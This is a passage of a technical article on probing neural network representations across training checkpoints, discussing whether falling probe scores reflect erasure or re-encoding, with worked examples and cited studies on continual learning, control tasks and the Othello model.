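The last row of the table applies to only one site (a layer and position), so the next step is to retrain the probe at others. The best score across many sites tends to be too high because each score is noisy. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the site on one set of examples and scoring it on another. Averaging activations over all the positions in a text is a common shortcut, but it can hide a property. If only one of twelve positions encodes the property, averaging shrinks the signal to a twelfth of its size.

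Probe accuracy can fall even at the right site because the information is encoded at a smaller scale. Gu and colleagues measured how much image features vary along each direction in a 512-dimensional representation while a network learned 100 classes in groups of ten. When the network trained on all the classes seen so far, the number of high-variance directions grew, and about 80 were enough for good accuracy at the end. With ordinary fine-tuning on one group after another, the number didn't grow. Gu and colleagues conclude that the network forgot old classes because it reduced the variance along their directions. But low variance alone isn't erasure, and may only be the small-scale encoding described earlier.

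A toy example shows how such an encoding can lower a probe's score. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal frequency. The representation has two coordinates: s·y, which gives the label exactly, and a cue that equals y in 80% of cases and −y in the rest. A ridge probe minimises the mean squared error plus 0.01 times the sum of its squared weights. When s is 1, the exact coordinate contributes about 0.98 to the probe's output and the cue only 0.01, so accuracy is 100%.

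If further training shrinks s to 0.05, the exact coordinate needs a weight of 20 to contribute 1 to the output. That weight would add 0.01 × 400 = 4 to the penalty, far more than the error it would remove. In the best probe, the exact coordinate now contributes 0.14 and the cue contributes 0.51, so the output has the cue's sign whenever the two disagree. Accuracy falls to 80%, although the exact coordinate still gives the label exactly. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation at that checkpoint restores accuracy to 100%.

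Standardising works this well only when the property lies along a single coordinate. When the property is spread over many coordinates, each one may vary a lot for other reasons while the variation along the direction that encodes the property stays small. The researcher should also try a wide range of penalties at every checkpoint and choose among them using separate examples, because a penalty tuned at the first checkpoint may be far too strong at the last.

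The number of labels also matters. A linear probe on d coordinates can fit any assignment of yes-or-no labels to d + 1 examples, unless the examples are arranged in an unusual way. With 4,096 coordinates and 2,000 labels, perfect training accuracy is no evidence about the representation, and test accuracy may be low only because the probe has too few labels. Plotting test accuracy against the number of labels at both checkpoints helps show whether this explains the decline. If the later checkpoint's curve is still rising towards the earlier one's, the probe needs more labels. If both curves have levelled off with a gap between them, more labels are unlikely to close it.

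### Cross-entropy, seeds and floors

It helps to report both accuracy and cross-entropy because they fail in different ways. If a balanced yes-or-no probe's probability for the correct answer falls from 0.51 to 0.49 on many examples, accuracy drops sharply on those examples, but cross-entropy rises by only about 0.06 bits per example. If cross-entropy rises while accuracy holds, the probe may have become overconfident. To test this, the researcher can multiply all the probe's scores by a single number, chosen on separate examples, and recompute the cross-entropy. If cross-entropy returns to its earlier level, the rise was due to poor calibration.

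Differences between random seeds can be as large as the effect under study. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model. One dataset contained pairs of sentences whose moral character depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him. He repeated the experiment with four random splits into training and test examples. The average accuracy across layers first reached 70% at step 4,000 for two of the splits and at step 7,000 for the other two. A researcher with one split could easily have misdated the change by 3,000 steps, and could misdate a decline in the same way. Using the same splits at every checkpoint and comparing scores within each split removes the variation that comes from some splits being harder than others.

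The floor is the score a probe would get without the information in question. Chance is the right floor only when nothing else predicts the label. In the ridge example, a probe that uses only the cue scores 80%, so a fall from 95% to 80% would mean that the probe no longer gets any information beyond the cue, even though 80% looks like a good score. The cue alone provides about 0.28 bits of information about the label.

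Reblitz-Richardson estimated a floor for each probe using a classifier that was given only the words in each sentence, without their order. This classifier scored 0.86 on a simpler dataset, in which one morally loaded word replaced a neutral one, and 0.63 on the contextual pairs. At step 36,000, the probes scored 0.96 on the simpler dataset and 0.77 on the contextual pairs. The contextual probe was therefore 14 points above its floor, compared with 10 for the other probe, even though its score was lower.

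An untrained network gives another baseline, because random weights still pass on much of the input. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, linear probes had to distinguish Python constructs, such as a `for` loop, from the same words in other roles. Their median accuracy was 0.653 on an untrained model, versus 0.50 with shuffled labels.

### Evidence from continual learning

Continual learning is a good place to test these distinctions because a network often stops performing an old task soon after it starts learning a new one. Davari and colleagues retrained a linear classifier on the old task's data before and after the network learned the new task, and defined representation forgetting as the fall in the classifier's test accuracy. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that the term still has no settled meaning, and other researchers measure it differently.

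In one experiment, Davari and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on ImageNet and then on datasets of indoor scenes, birds and flowers. Under ordinary fine-tuning, ImageNet accuracy fell heavily with the original output layer but much less with the retrained classifier. The retrained classifier's accuracy could rival the results from two methods designed to reduce forgetting. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the network to keep reproducing its earlier outputs. Davari and colleagues concluded that the representations often underwent little forgetting even without such methods.

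*Lost or Hidden?* looks at smaller pieces of the representation. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a representation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number tends to respond to a recurring visual pattern, which the paper treats as a concept. They fitted the autoencoder to a task's images when the network had just learned that task and kept it fixed afterwards. They also fitted the least-squares map described above, from the later representation back to the earlier one. A concept then has five possible outcomes:

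- retained: it is active both before and after the later training
- seemingly deleted: it was active before and is inactive after
- recovered: it was inactive after, but becomes active again once the map is applied
- decodable: the map doesn't restore it, but a new classifier can predict it from the later representation
- lost: neither the map nor a new classifier recovers it

The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning with EWC, LwF and DER++, three methods for reducing forgetting. DER++ replays stored examples along with the network's old outputs. The table shows the accuracy of the network's own output layer on the first of two tasks made from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The last two columns summarise the results for concepts. These results were broadly similar on a second dataset.

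| Method | First-task accuracy before second task | After | Seemingly deleted concepts | New classifiers' predictions of inactive concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 93.3% | 66.9% | More | Worse |
| EWC | 72.3% | 46.1% | More | Better |
| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% | Fewer | Worse |
| LwF | 91.4% | 90.8% | Fewer | Better |

Lower output accuracy does not always mean that less information is recoverable. The network lost far more first-task accuracy with EWC than with DER++, but new classifiers could predict its inactive concepts better with EWC. In a longer experiment with ten tasks, the aligned probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant under LwF but fell somewhat under the other methods as more tasks followed.

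A nonlinear change could explain the accuracy that alignment failed to restore, but the researchers found no significant gain from a simple nonlinear map. That counts against a nonlinear change that such a map could learn from the available images, though a more complicated one remains possible. Some of the task labels may also have become readable from different features, as in the cat and car example. The paper doesn't rule this out because it compares frozen and aligned probes for those labels, but not retrained ones.

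No concept met the paper's criterion for "lost", but this is weak evidence that nothing disappeared, because the criterion was an F1 score of exactly zero. A classifier scores zero only if it never correctly identifies an active case, and random guessing would usually do better. The range of scores is more informative because it shows that some concepts remained easy to predict while others became much harder.

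Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, distinguish the storage of knowledge in saved checkpoints, its representation in the network's features, and its accessibility to the network's own output. They argue that forgetting is mainly a failure of accessibility. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten tasks in sequence, each with ten classes of images, without any measures against forgetting. Output accuracy on the first task fell from 0.548 to 0.000, while the accuracy of a linear probe retrained on the last block of layers fell only from 0.616 to 0.468. They call the difference between the final probe accuracy and the final output accuracy the accessibility gap, which here is 0.468.

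An output accuracy of zero is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so the output layer had probably stopped predicting any of the first task's classes. That is not evidence about the features. The layer sweep is more useful. Probe accuracy rose slightly in the first two blocks, from 0.645 to 0.667 and from 0.640 to 0.663, and barely changed in the third, so the decline arose in the last block, even though the classes were still as readable as before in that block's input.

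The main objection is that a successful probe needn't show that the network retained anything it learned from the task. Trivedi and Melwani attribute this point to van de Ven and colleagues. He is also a co-author of the paper that works it out in detail, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. A network's features often separate the classes of a task fairly well before it has trained on that task. Hess and colleagues therefore divide the accuracy lost after training on a task by the accuracy gained during it:

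relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

Suppose a probe scores 60% on five classes before the network trains on them, 70% just after and 61% later. It has lost only 9 points, but that is most of the 10 it gained, so its relative forgetting is 0.9. The accuracy of the network's own output might go from 20%, the chance level, to 70% and then 25%. The relative forgetting is again 0.9, because the output has lost 45 of the 50 points it gained.

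Hess and colleagues trained a network on 19 tasks of five image classes each. For most tasks, both the probe and the output lost nearly all the accuracy they had gained. The first few tasks seemed to be exceptions, since the probe kept more of its gain. To find out why, they trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out, and probed both networks for that task. For every task they tested, the difference in probe accuracy shrank to almost zero by the end of training. A probe could therefore score nearly as well on a network that had never trained on the task, because the other tasks had taught that network similar features.

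These small absolute losses still mattered. Hess and colleagues compared the network with an ensemble of copies saved after each task, which learned in the same way but forgot nothing. The ensemble's features were better for a task that neither had trained on. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) cites this result as evidence that seemingly mild forgetting does harm, and uses the same ensemble as a control.

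Trivedi and Melwani answer the objection with three sources of evidence that they say are independent: the saved checkpoints still work, probe accuracy remains high, and a new output layer on the frozen network reaches 0.415, or 75.7% of the original accuracy. But only linear probing gives evidence about the final network. The saved checkpoints contain the old weights, and the new output layer is itself a retrained linear probe. It scores 0.053 below the other probe on what should be the same features, probably because the two were fitted differently.

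They also give no score for an untrained network, and the share of the network's gain that was lost depends on that score. Later training removed 69% of the gain on the first task if an untrained ResNet-18 scored 0.40 on it, but 29% if it scored 0.10.

If a retrained probe can decode a property, the representation contains it, whichever task put it there, so the objection doesn't show that the property was erased. The objection matters more when a researcher claims that the network has kept what it learned from a particular task. That claim should be tested by comparing the network with one that never trained on the task.

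### Classifiers that train alongside the network

A score can also fall because the classifier was trained at the same time as the network. In adversarial training, for example, a network is trained on its main task and also trained to make a classifier fail at predicting some attribute, such as the gender of a text's author. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that the jointly trained classifier fell close to chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished representations recovered the attribute well above chance. The network had learned to make one particular classifier fail, so that classifier's score was a poor measure of whether others could recover the attribute.

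Something similar happens in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of chosen training data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested seven methods for making a ResNet-18 forget one class of CIFAR-10. Several reduced the network's accuracy on that class to zero, yet a retrained linear probe could still identify it. Hess and colleagues' objection applies here too, since a probe might also identify the class in a network that had never seen it. The right comparison is therefore with a network retrained without the class, which the paper includes as a baseline.

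A language model's output layer is another classifier that trains alongside the representation. It has a row of weights w for each vocabulary token, and the token's score is the product h·w with the final representation h. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, split the change in this score between two checkpoints into three parts:

Δ(h·w) = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

The middle term can change the model's answer even if the representation stays the same. By step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a linear probe classified sentence subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's accuracy in choosing between verb forms was still at chance.

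He and colleagues also took representations from step 1,000 of the smaller Pythia-1B and read them with the output layer from the end of training. Accuracy on verb forms rose from 0.800 to 0.925. But when they first rotated the final output layer to match the step-1,000 one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 0.566. A rotation is fitted to the whole matrix at once, so it can fit well overall and still distort the comparison being tested. The least-squares map avoids this problem by fitting each coordinate separately, which is a reason to prefer it for aligned probes. Rotation is better for testing the narrower claim that the representation has only rotated.

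### When the measuring tool creates or hides a change

The ceiling on accuracy can hide changes in the representation over most of a training run. Reblitz-Richardson probed OLMo-2 1B at 37 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 36,000. On the simpler moral dataset, average accuracy across layers reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then hardly changed. The encoding could have weakened a good deal after that without lowering accuracy much.

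To get past the ceiling, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded how much it took to bring a probe's accuracy below 60%. The average fell almost fourfold, from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but most of this drop came from a change in the scale of the activations, not from a more fragile encoding. If all the activations in a layer shrink by half, half as much noise has the same effect, even though the classes are as well separated as before relative to the size of the activations. When he expressed the noise relative to the typical activation size, the values stayed roughly flat, at about 14 to 15.

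Dividing by scale can also create a trend. *Calibrated concept profiles* tracks how strongly a model's neurons respond to 169 Python constructs over training. The response shrank for 148 of them in raw units, but grew for 144 when measured in units of each neuron's ordinary spread, because that spread had also shrunk. Standardising is still right for fitting a probe, but a claim that an encoding has grown or weakened should be reported with both the raw and standardised sizes.

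The choice of checkpoints can matter just as much. He and colleagues fitted a dictionary of directions, called features, to the rows of Pythia-1B's output layer at 32 checkpoints. Each row is approximately a sum of a few features, and each feature can grow or shrink over training. With all 32 checkpoints, 24% of the features were "early-decaying", meaning they peaked early and then faded. When the researchers fitted a dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onward, the share was 0.02%.

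The first 256 steps are a tiny part of training, but they include the random initial weights and the model's first rapid changes. The early-decaying features may describe real events in those steps, or they may partly result from forcing one dictionary to cover both random and trained weights. Either way, the 24% doesn't measure how much the model discarded over the rest of training. This dictionary describes weights, but one fitted to activations could have the same problem. Refitting that dictionary without the earliest checkpoints would show whether it does.

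## Testing for a nonlinear encoding

If a retrained linear probe still scores lower at the later checkpoint after these checks, the network may have erased the property or re-encoded it in a form that no weighted sum of the activations can recover. A nonlinear probe can often recover the property from such an encoding. But a strong enough probe can also compute the property from other information in the representation, so its success is harder to interpret than a linear probe's.

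### Fitting probes of rising capacity

The researcher fits several probes of different capacity at both checkpoints. The table lists a typical set for a yes-or-no property and a representation with 4,096 coordinates. Each weighted sum includes an offset.

| Probe | How it scores an example | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One weighted sum of the coordinates | 4,097 |
| Rank-one quadratic | The product of two weighted sums, plus a third | 12,291 |
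| Full quadratic | A weighted sum of all coordinates and all products of two coordinates | 8,394,753 |
| MLP with 100 hidden units | A weighted sum of 100 ReLU units, each fed by its own weighted sum | 409,801 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | The same with 1,000 units | 4,098,001 |

If two bits a and b each take the value −1 or +1, their product is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so a rank-one quadratic probe can read their XOR. It can also read a property that depends on how far the representation lies from zero along some direction, because squaring a weighted sum removes its sign. MLPs can approximate both of these functions and less regular ones.

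The full quadratic probe has more parameters than the wide MLP and overfits easily. One remedy is to fit it only on the 50 directions along which the activations vary most, which leaves 1,326 parameters. But this discards the low-variance directions, where the property may now lie.

As with linear probes, the comparison is fair only if the probes get the same examples, splits and tuning effort at both checkpoints. Every probe in the table can represent the same function as the linear one, so a nonlinear probe that scores below it has overfitted or trained badly. The researcher should fix that before making any comparison.

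She then tracks the gap between the nonlinear and linear scores, measured in bits as the linear probe's test cross-entropy minus the nonlinear probe's. The table shows usable information at the early and later checkpoints for three invented outcomes, each for a balanced yes-or-no property.

| Outcome | Linear probe | MLP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening gap | 0.90 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.03 → 0.51 |
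| Parallel fall | 0.90 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.43 | 0.03 → 0.03 |
| In between | 0.90 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.25 |

When the gap widens, most of the decline must come from re-encoding. Usable information is a lower bound on mutual information, so the later representation still carries at least 0.91 of the possible 1 bit, apart from sampling noise. Erasure can therefore account for at most 0.09 of the 0.50 bits that the linear probe lost.

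A parallel fall is consistent with both explanations. The network may have erased about half a bit, or it may have moved the property into a code that this MLP can't learn from the available data, as with the encrypted text described earlier. A wider MLP or more labels might produce a gap. If they don't, she can conclude only that probes up to that capacity, trained on that much data, do not recover the property.

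In the third case, information loss explains at most 0.35 bits of the decline, so at least 0.15 bits is due to re-encoding. The other 0.35 bits could have either cause.

### What a strong probe can compute for itself

In the toy network from earlier, the later representation holds only a and b, yet an MLP probe recovers their XOR perfectly. So the XOR counts as re-encoded, but the network may no longer compute it anywhere. The network may only pass on the two bits, and the probe may be computing the XOR from them.

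Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raise the general objection that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses nothing about the input. The injectivity results therefore suggest that a strong enough probe could read any property the text determines at every checkpoint, even the untrained one.

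A widening gap therefore rules out erasure as the main cause, but it doesn't show how much the trained network contributes to the MLP's score. One way to estimate this is to fit the same MLP to an untrained network's representations, or to the raw input. If it recovers 0.9 bits there too, its 0.91 bits at the later checkpoint reveal little about what training produced. If it recovers only 0.1 bits, training must account for most of the 0.91. Liu and colleagues got high scores from a randomly initialised RoBERTa, which shows why this baseline is necessary.

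### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for one shortcut a probe can take, which is to identify the word and recall its label. A control task uses the same inputs and label set as the real task, but gives each distinct word a random label that it keeps in every sentence. For example, a control task for parts of speech might label "light" a preposition everywhere, even though real sentences use it as a noun, a verb or an adjective. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

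They tested this on ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, with 45 part-of-speech labels.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

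The large MLP beat the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one, so the smaller gain could easily come from memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of the MLP's capacity to memorise while barely lowering its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual way of limiting such probes, did not reliably help.

The MLP also mistagged singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural more often than the linear probe did. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it combined separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a proper noun, which a linear probe is less able to do. If so, the MLP computed the distinction itself instead of reading it from ELMo.

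When a probe's score falls, the researcher should run the control task at both the earlier and later checkpoints.

| Accuracy (%) | Early | Later, result A | Later, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, real task | 92 | 75 | 75 |
| MLP, real task | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| MLP, control task | 62 | 60 | 90 |
| MLP selectivity | 32 | 32 | 2 |

The gap between the two probes widens from 2 to 17 points in both cases. In result A, the MLP is no better at memorising labels than before, so memorising probably doesn't explain its steady score. In result B, the MLP can memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so it may have reached 92% by learning each word's usual part of speech. Control accuracy can't confirm this, because it measures what a probe could memorise rather than what it used on the real task.

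Control tasks can also change how we interpret the original decline. A linear probe scored 0.6 points lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe could rely on it less. Similarly, a probe's accuracy might fall between checkpoints because a shortcut such as word identity has become harder to read, even if the network's encoding of grammar hasn't weakened.

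However, a probe with high selectivity may still be computing the property itself. Suppose a representation consists of 20 independent bits, and the property is the XOR of the first two. An MLP with two hidden units and 45 fitted parameters can compute that XOR exactly. Such a small probe can't memorise a random label for each of the roughly one million possible inputs, so its control accuracy would stay close to 50%. Its selectivity would therefore be nearly 50 points, even though the network only copied its input. Control tasks test whether a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, so they can miss a probe that computes the property with a simple rule.

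A second problem is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method, which extracts a property by prompting the model, reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task. The method scored lowest on selectivity of those tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's contribution. A control label is a function of word identity, which is usually present in the representation.

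The random labels should also match the shortcut the researcher suspects, which need not be word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

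The paper scores these probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

### Trading accuracy against complexity

A researcher can compare the best accuracy available at each level of probe complexity instead of picking one probe. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue for this in *Pareto Probing* because optimising accuracy or complexity alone gives absurd results. The most accurate probe may reveal only what the sentence contains. Judged on simplicity alone, the best representation is often a one-hot vector, which gives each word its own coordinate and holds no information about context.

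A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. On a plot of accuracy against complexity, these probes form a frontier, and the area under it is the Pareto hypervolume. For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, which measures the matrix's overall size. For MLPs, they shuffled the labels and measured how accurately the same architecture could fit the shuffled training data. Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, separate occurrences of a word get unrelated labels, and accuracy is measured on the training examples.

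You can compare two checkpoints in the same way. In this invented example, probe complexity runs from 0 to 1, and no probe with complexity below 0.2 works at all.

| Best accuracy | Early | Later, harder code | Later, lower throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.825 |
| Complexity 0.6 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.825 |
| Hypervolume | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The two later frontiers have the same area but support different conclusions. In the first, a complex probe recovers everything, so the property has become harder to read. In the second, a more complex probe does no better, so the property may have been erased. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting the area without the curve.

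The choice of property also matters, because a change in probe score may have little to do with how the network handles context if the property is mostly a matter of word identity. In their experiments on part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot vectors and fastText's fixed word vectors beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. The task was too easy to show what context adds. In English, looking up each word's label in the training data gave 86% accuracy. They then tried dependency parsing, which requires the grammatical structure of the whole sentence. BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors, though in Marathi fastText stayed slightly ahead.

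### A target that linear removal left behind

In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026), linear and nonlinear probes led to opposite conclusions about the same representations, taken from models that predict the properties of molecules. Steier wanted to measure what these models encode about a molecule's geometry (the arrangement of its atoms) separately from its composition. He described the composition of each of 2,000 small organic molecules with six numbers: the fractions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, and the number of atoms. He then used linear regression to predict each coordinate of the representation from these numbers and kept only the residual, the part the regression did not predict.

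As a check, he then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from the residual. He scored the predictions with R², the share of variance predicted, where 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

| Model | Ridge regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| MACE, pretrained | −0.003 | 0.95 |
| ANI-2x | −0.002 | 0.93 |
| ViSNet | −0.003 | 0.89 |
| SchNet | −0.003 | 0.85 |
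| MACE, trained on small molecules | −0.003 | 0.71 |
| DimeNet++ | −0.003 | 0.68 |

Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before. Steier says their scores on residuals are inflated because the trees reconstruct the target from nonlinear functions of composition that the linear regression did not remove. He recommends linear probes for residuals.

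But that account also implies that the information was still there. A small example shows how this can happen. Let z be a composition value that is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and let the representation be (z, z³). Linear removal reduces the first coordinate to zero. The best linear prediction of z³ is 3.4z, so the second coordinate becomes z³ − 3.4z:

| z | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
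| Residual | −1.2 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 1.2 |

The residual has zero correlation with z, so a linear probe gets an R² of 0. But the residual's four values are all different, so a decision tree recovers z exactly, with an R² of 1. Ridge regression gets a zero in Steier's table for a similar reason. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element fractions, and he had removed everything in the representation that correlated with those fractions.

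Steier scored his probes by cross-validation, on molecules outside the training folds, so the trees can't have succeeded by memorising individual molecules. They correctly detect that the representation still carries information about composition, which ridge regression misses. The word "inflated" applies to the separate question of how much of a nonlinear probe's score comes from geometry. The trees' success doesn't show that the models store mass as such. Composition limits which geometries are possible, so the trees may have inferred some of the composition from the arrangement of the atoms. Fitting the same trees to an untrained model's representations would help separate what training added from what the probe computed.

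The paper's results for the gap between two of a molecule's energy levels need the same care. Ridge regression on ANI-2x's residual scored 0.331 and an MLP scored 0.784, and Steier concludes that the model encodes rich geometric information in a nonlinear form. But the MLP must also have recovered some of the composition, because composition linearly explains 0.389 of the variance and a prediction uncorrelated with that part can't score above 0.611. The two scores also come from slightly different versions of the removal step. Ridge regression scored 0.276 with the version used for the MLP.

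Methods that remove a concept linearly can reduce a linear probe to chance while leaving the concept readable by other means. Ordinary training could do the same, so a linear test alone is not enough to show that a concept was erased.

### Choosing nonlinear probes by symmetry

Researchers usually choose a nonlinear probe by habit. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, propose deriving the choice from a symmetry. They prove that if two networks with linear output layers give the same output scores for every input, their final representations differ only by an invertible affine map, h′ = Ah + b, provided that the representations span the whole space and the output layers have full rank. Since the two networks behave identically, a property that a probe can read from one representation should be readable from the other with the same kind of probe.

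The first requirement is therefore that if f(h) is in the family of probes, f(Ah + b) must be too. The second, which keeps the probes simple, is that every probe must be a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. Lee and Kondor prove that the only continuous families meeting both requirements, apart from the one that contains only zero, are the polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are degree 1 and quadratic probes are degree 2.

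In one dimension, for example, a family that contains sin x must also contain sin 2x, sin 3x and so on to meet the first requirement, and no finite list of functions can generate them all. Polynomials don't have this problem, because replacing x by ax + b never raises the degree.

The lowest polynomial degree that can read a code then measures how hard the code is to read. Lee and Kondor hid two bits in 64 coordinates and tested whether probes could tell if the bits matched. A linear probe scored 0.501 and a quadratic probe scored 1.000. They also built tasks that require a given degree N, from 2 to 8. Polynomial probes of degree N − 1 scored at chance, and those of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995.

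The first requirement matters for comparing checkpoints because a probe that depends on particular coordinates can make drift look like loss. Quadratic probes that use only a few products of coordinates as a shortcut have this problem. Lee and Kondor fitted one with 50 products, then changed the coordinates by an affine map but kept the same choice of products. Its R² fell to −18.3. A full quadratic probe, converted to the new coordinates by algebra, gave the same scores as before.

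Low-rank quadratic probes have far fewer parameters than full quadratic probes, so they are less prone to overfitting. Lee and Kondor tested both on whether a subject and verb agree in number, which depends on the two words together. They trained 30 linear probes for each word, then combined the 60 scores. In Pythia-410M, the AUROC was 0.755 with a linear combination, 0.872 with a full quadratic one and 0.955 with a rank-one quadratic one. The full quadratic probe fitted its training data almost perfectly but did worse on new pairs, so if its score fell along with a linear probe's between checkpoints, the fall might only reflect overfitting.

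In the same experiment, Lee and Kondor paired subjects and verbs from different sentences to prevent shortcuts. The model had never processed the words in each pair together, so it could not have computed whether they agreed. The quadratic probe computed this itself from the grammatical number of each word.

The proposal is also limited because the symmetry is exact only at the final layer, and Lee and Kondor leave open what replaces it deeper in the network. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an affine map relates two checkpoints, because they behave differently from each other. Symmetry is also not a reason to reject MLPs, since an MLP of fixed width meets the first requirement by absorbing A and b into its first layer. It fails the second requirement because the sum of two MLPs with 100 hidden units each generally needs 200.

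### The Othello model and the choice of label

A linear probe sometimes fails because the researcher trained it to predict the wrong property. The best-known case involves a transformer trained on Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the transformer on 20 million random games to predict legal next moves. It received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

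They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly at every layer, while MLPs with one hidden layer did very well, so they concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained model but labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the lowest error at any layer.

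| Labels and probe | Li and colleagues, trained model | Li and colleagues, untrained model | Nanda and colleagues, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty, linear | 20.4% | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| Black, white or empty, MLP | 1.7% | 25.4% | 1.3% |
| Mine, yours or empty, linear | not tested | not tested | 0.4% |

The reason is that a disc's colour is another XOR. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then the product m·t, where 1 means black. If the representation holds m and t separately, a linear probe can read either one but not their product.

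The size of the linear probes' error fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed between black and white for the rest would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. The two linear probes' error rates lie on either side of that figure. The probes seem to have recovered little more than whether a square was occupied.

The untrained model helps answer the objection that a strong probe might compute the board itself. The MLP made errors on 25.4% of squares with the untrained model and 1.7% with the trained one. It therefore couldn't compute the board accurately from the move information that an untrained network preserves, which means the trained network had done most of the computation.

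Later work supports the change of labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same pattern in a separate test, with linear probe accuracy for "mine" and "yours" rising from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5%. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy with a method that matches representations to the board without labelled examples.

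*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) starts by observing that even the linear probes for "mine" and "yours" miss some structure. These probes treat each combination of square and label as a separate direction, although squares and colours are distinct concepts.

Whether an encoding counts as linear depends partly on the label the probe is trained to predict. Nanda and colleagues caution against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The network represents distance nonlinearly, but squared distance, which it represents linearly, may be the more natural quantity for that calculation.

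Both teams probed a fully trained model, but the same mismatch could arise during training. If an early checkpoint stored each disc's colour, and a later one stored whether the disc was "mine" or "yours" along with whose turn it was, a linear probe for colour would fall to about 76% accuracy, while an MLP would stay near its earlier score. The widening gap would show that the information had survived, and a rank-one quadratic probe would show that the new code was a product of two features.

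To identify those features, the researcher can split the data by a variable she suspects and fit a linear probe to each half. On black's turns, for example, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe for colour would succeed, and a separate one would succeed on white's turns. If no split restores the linear probe's accuracy, the encoding may still depend on a variable she hasn't tried.

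## Measuring how hard the property is to extract

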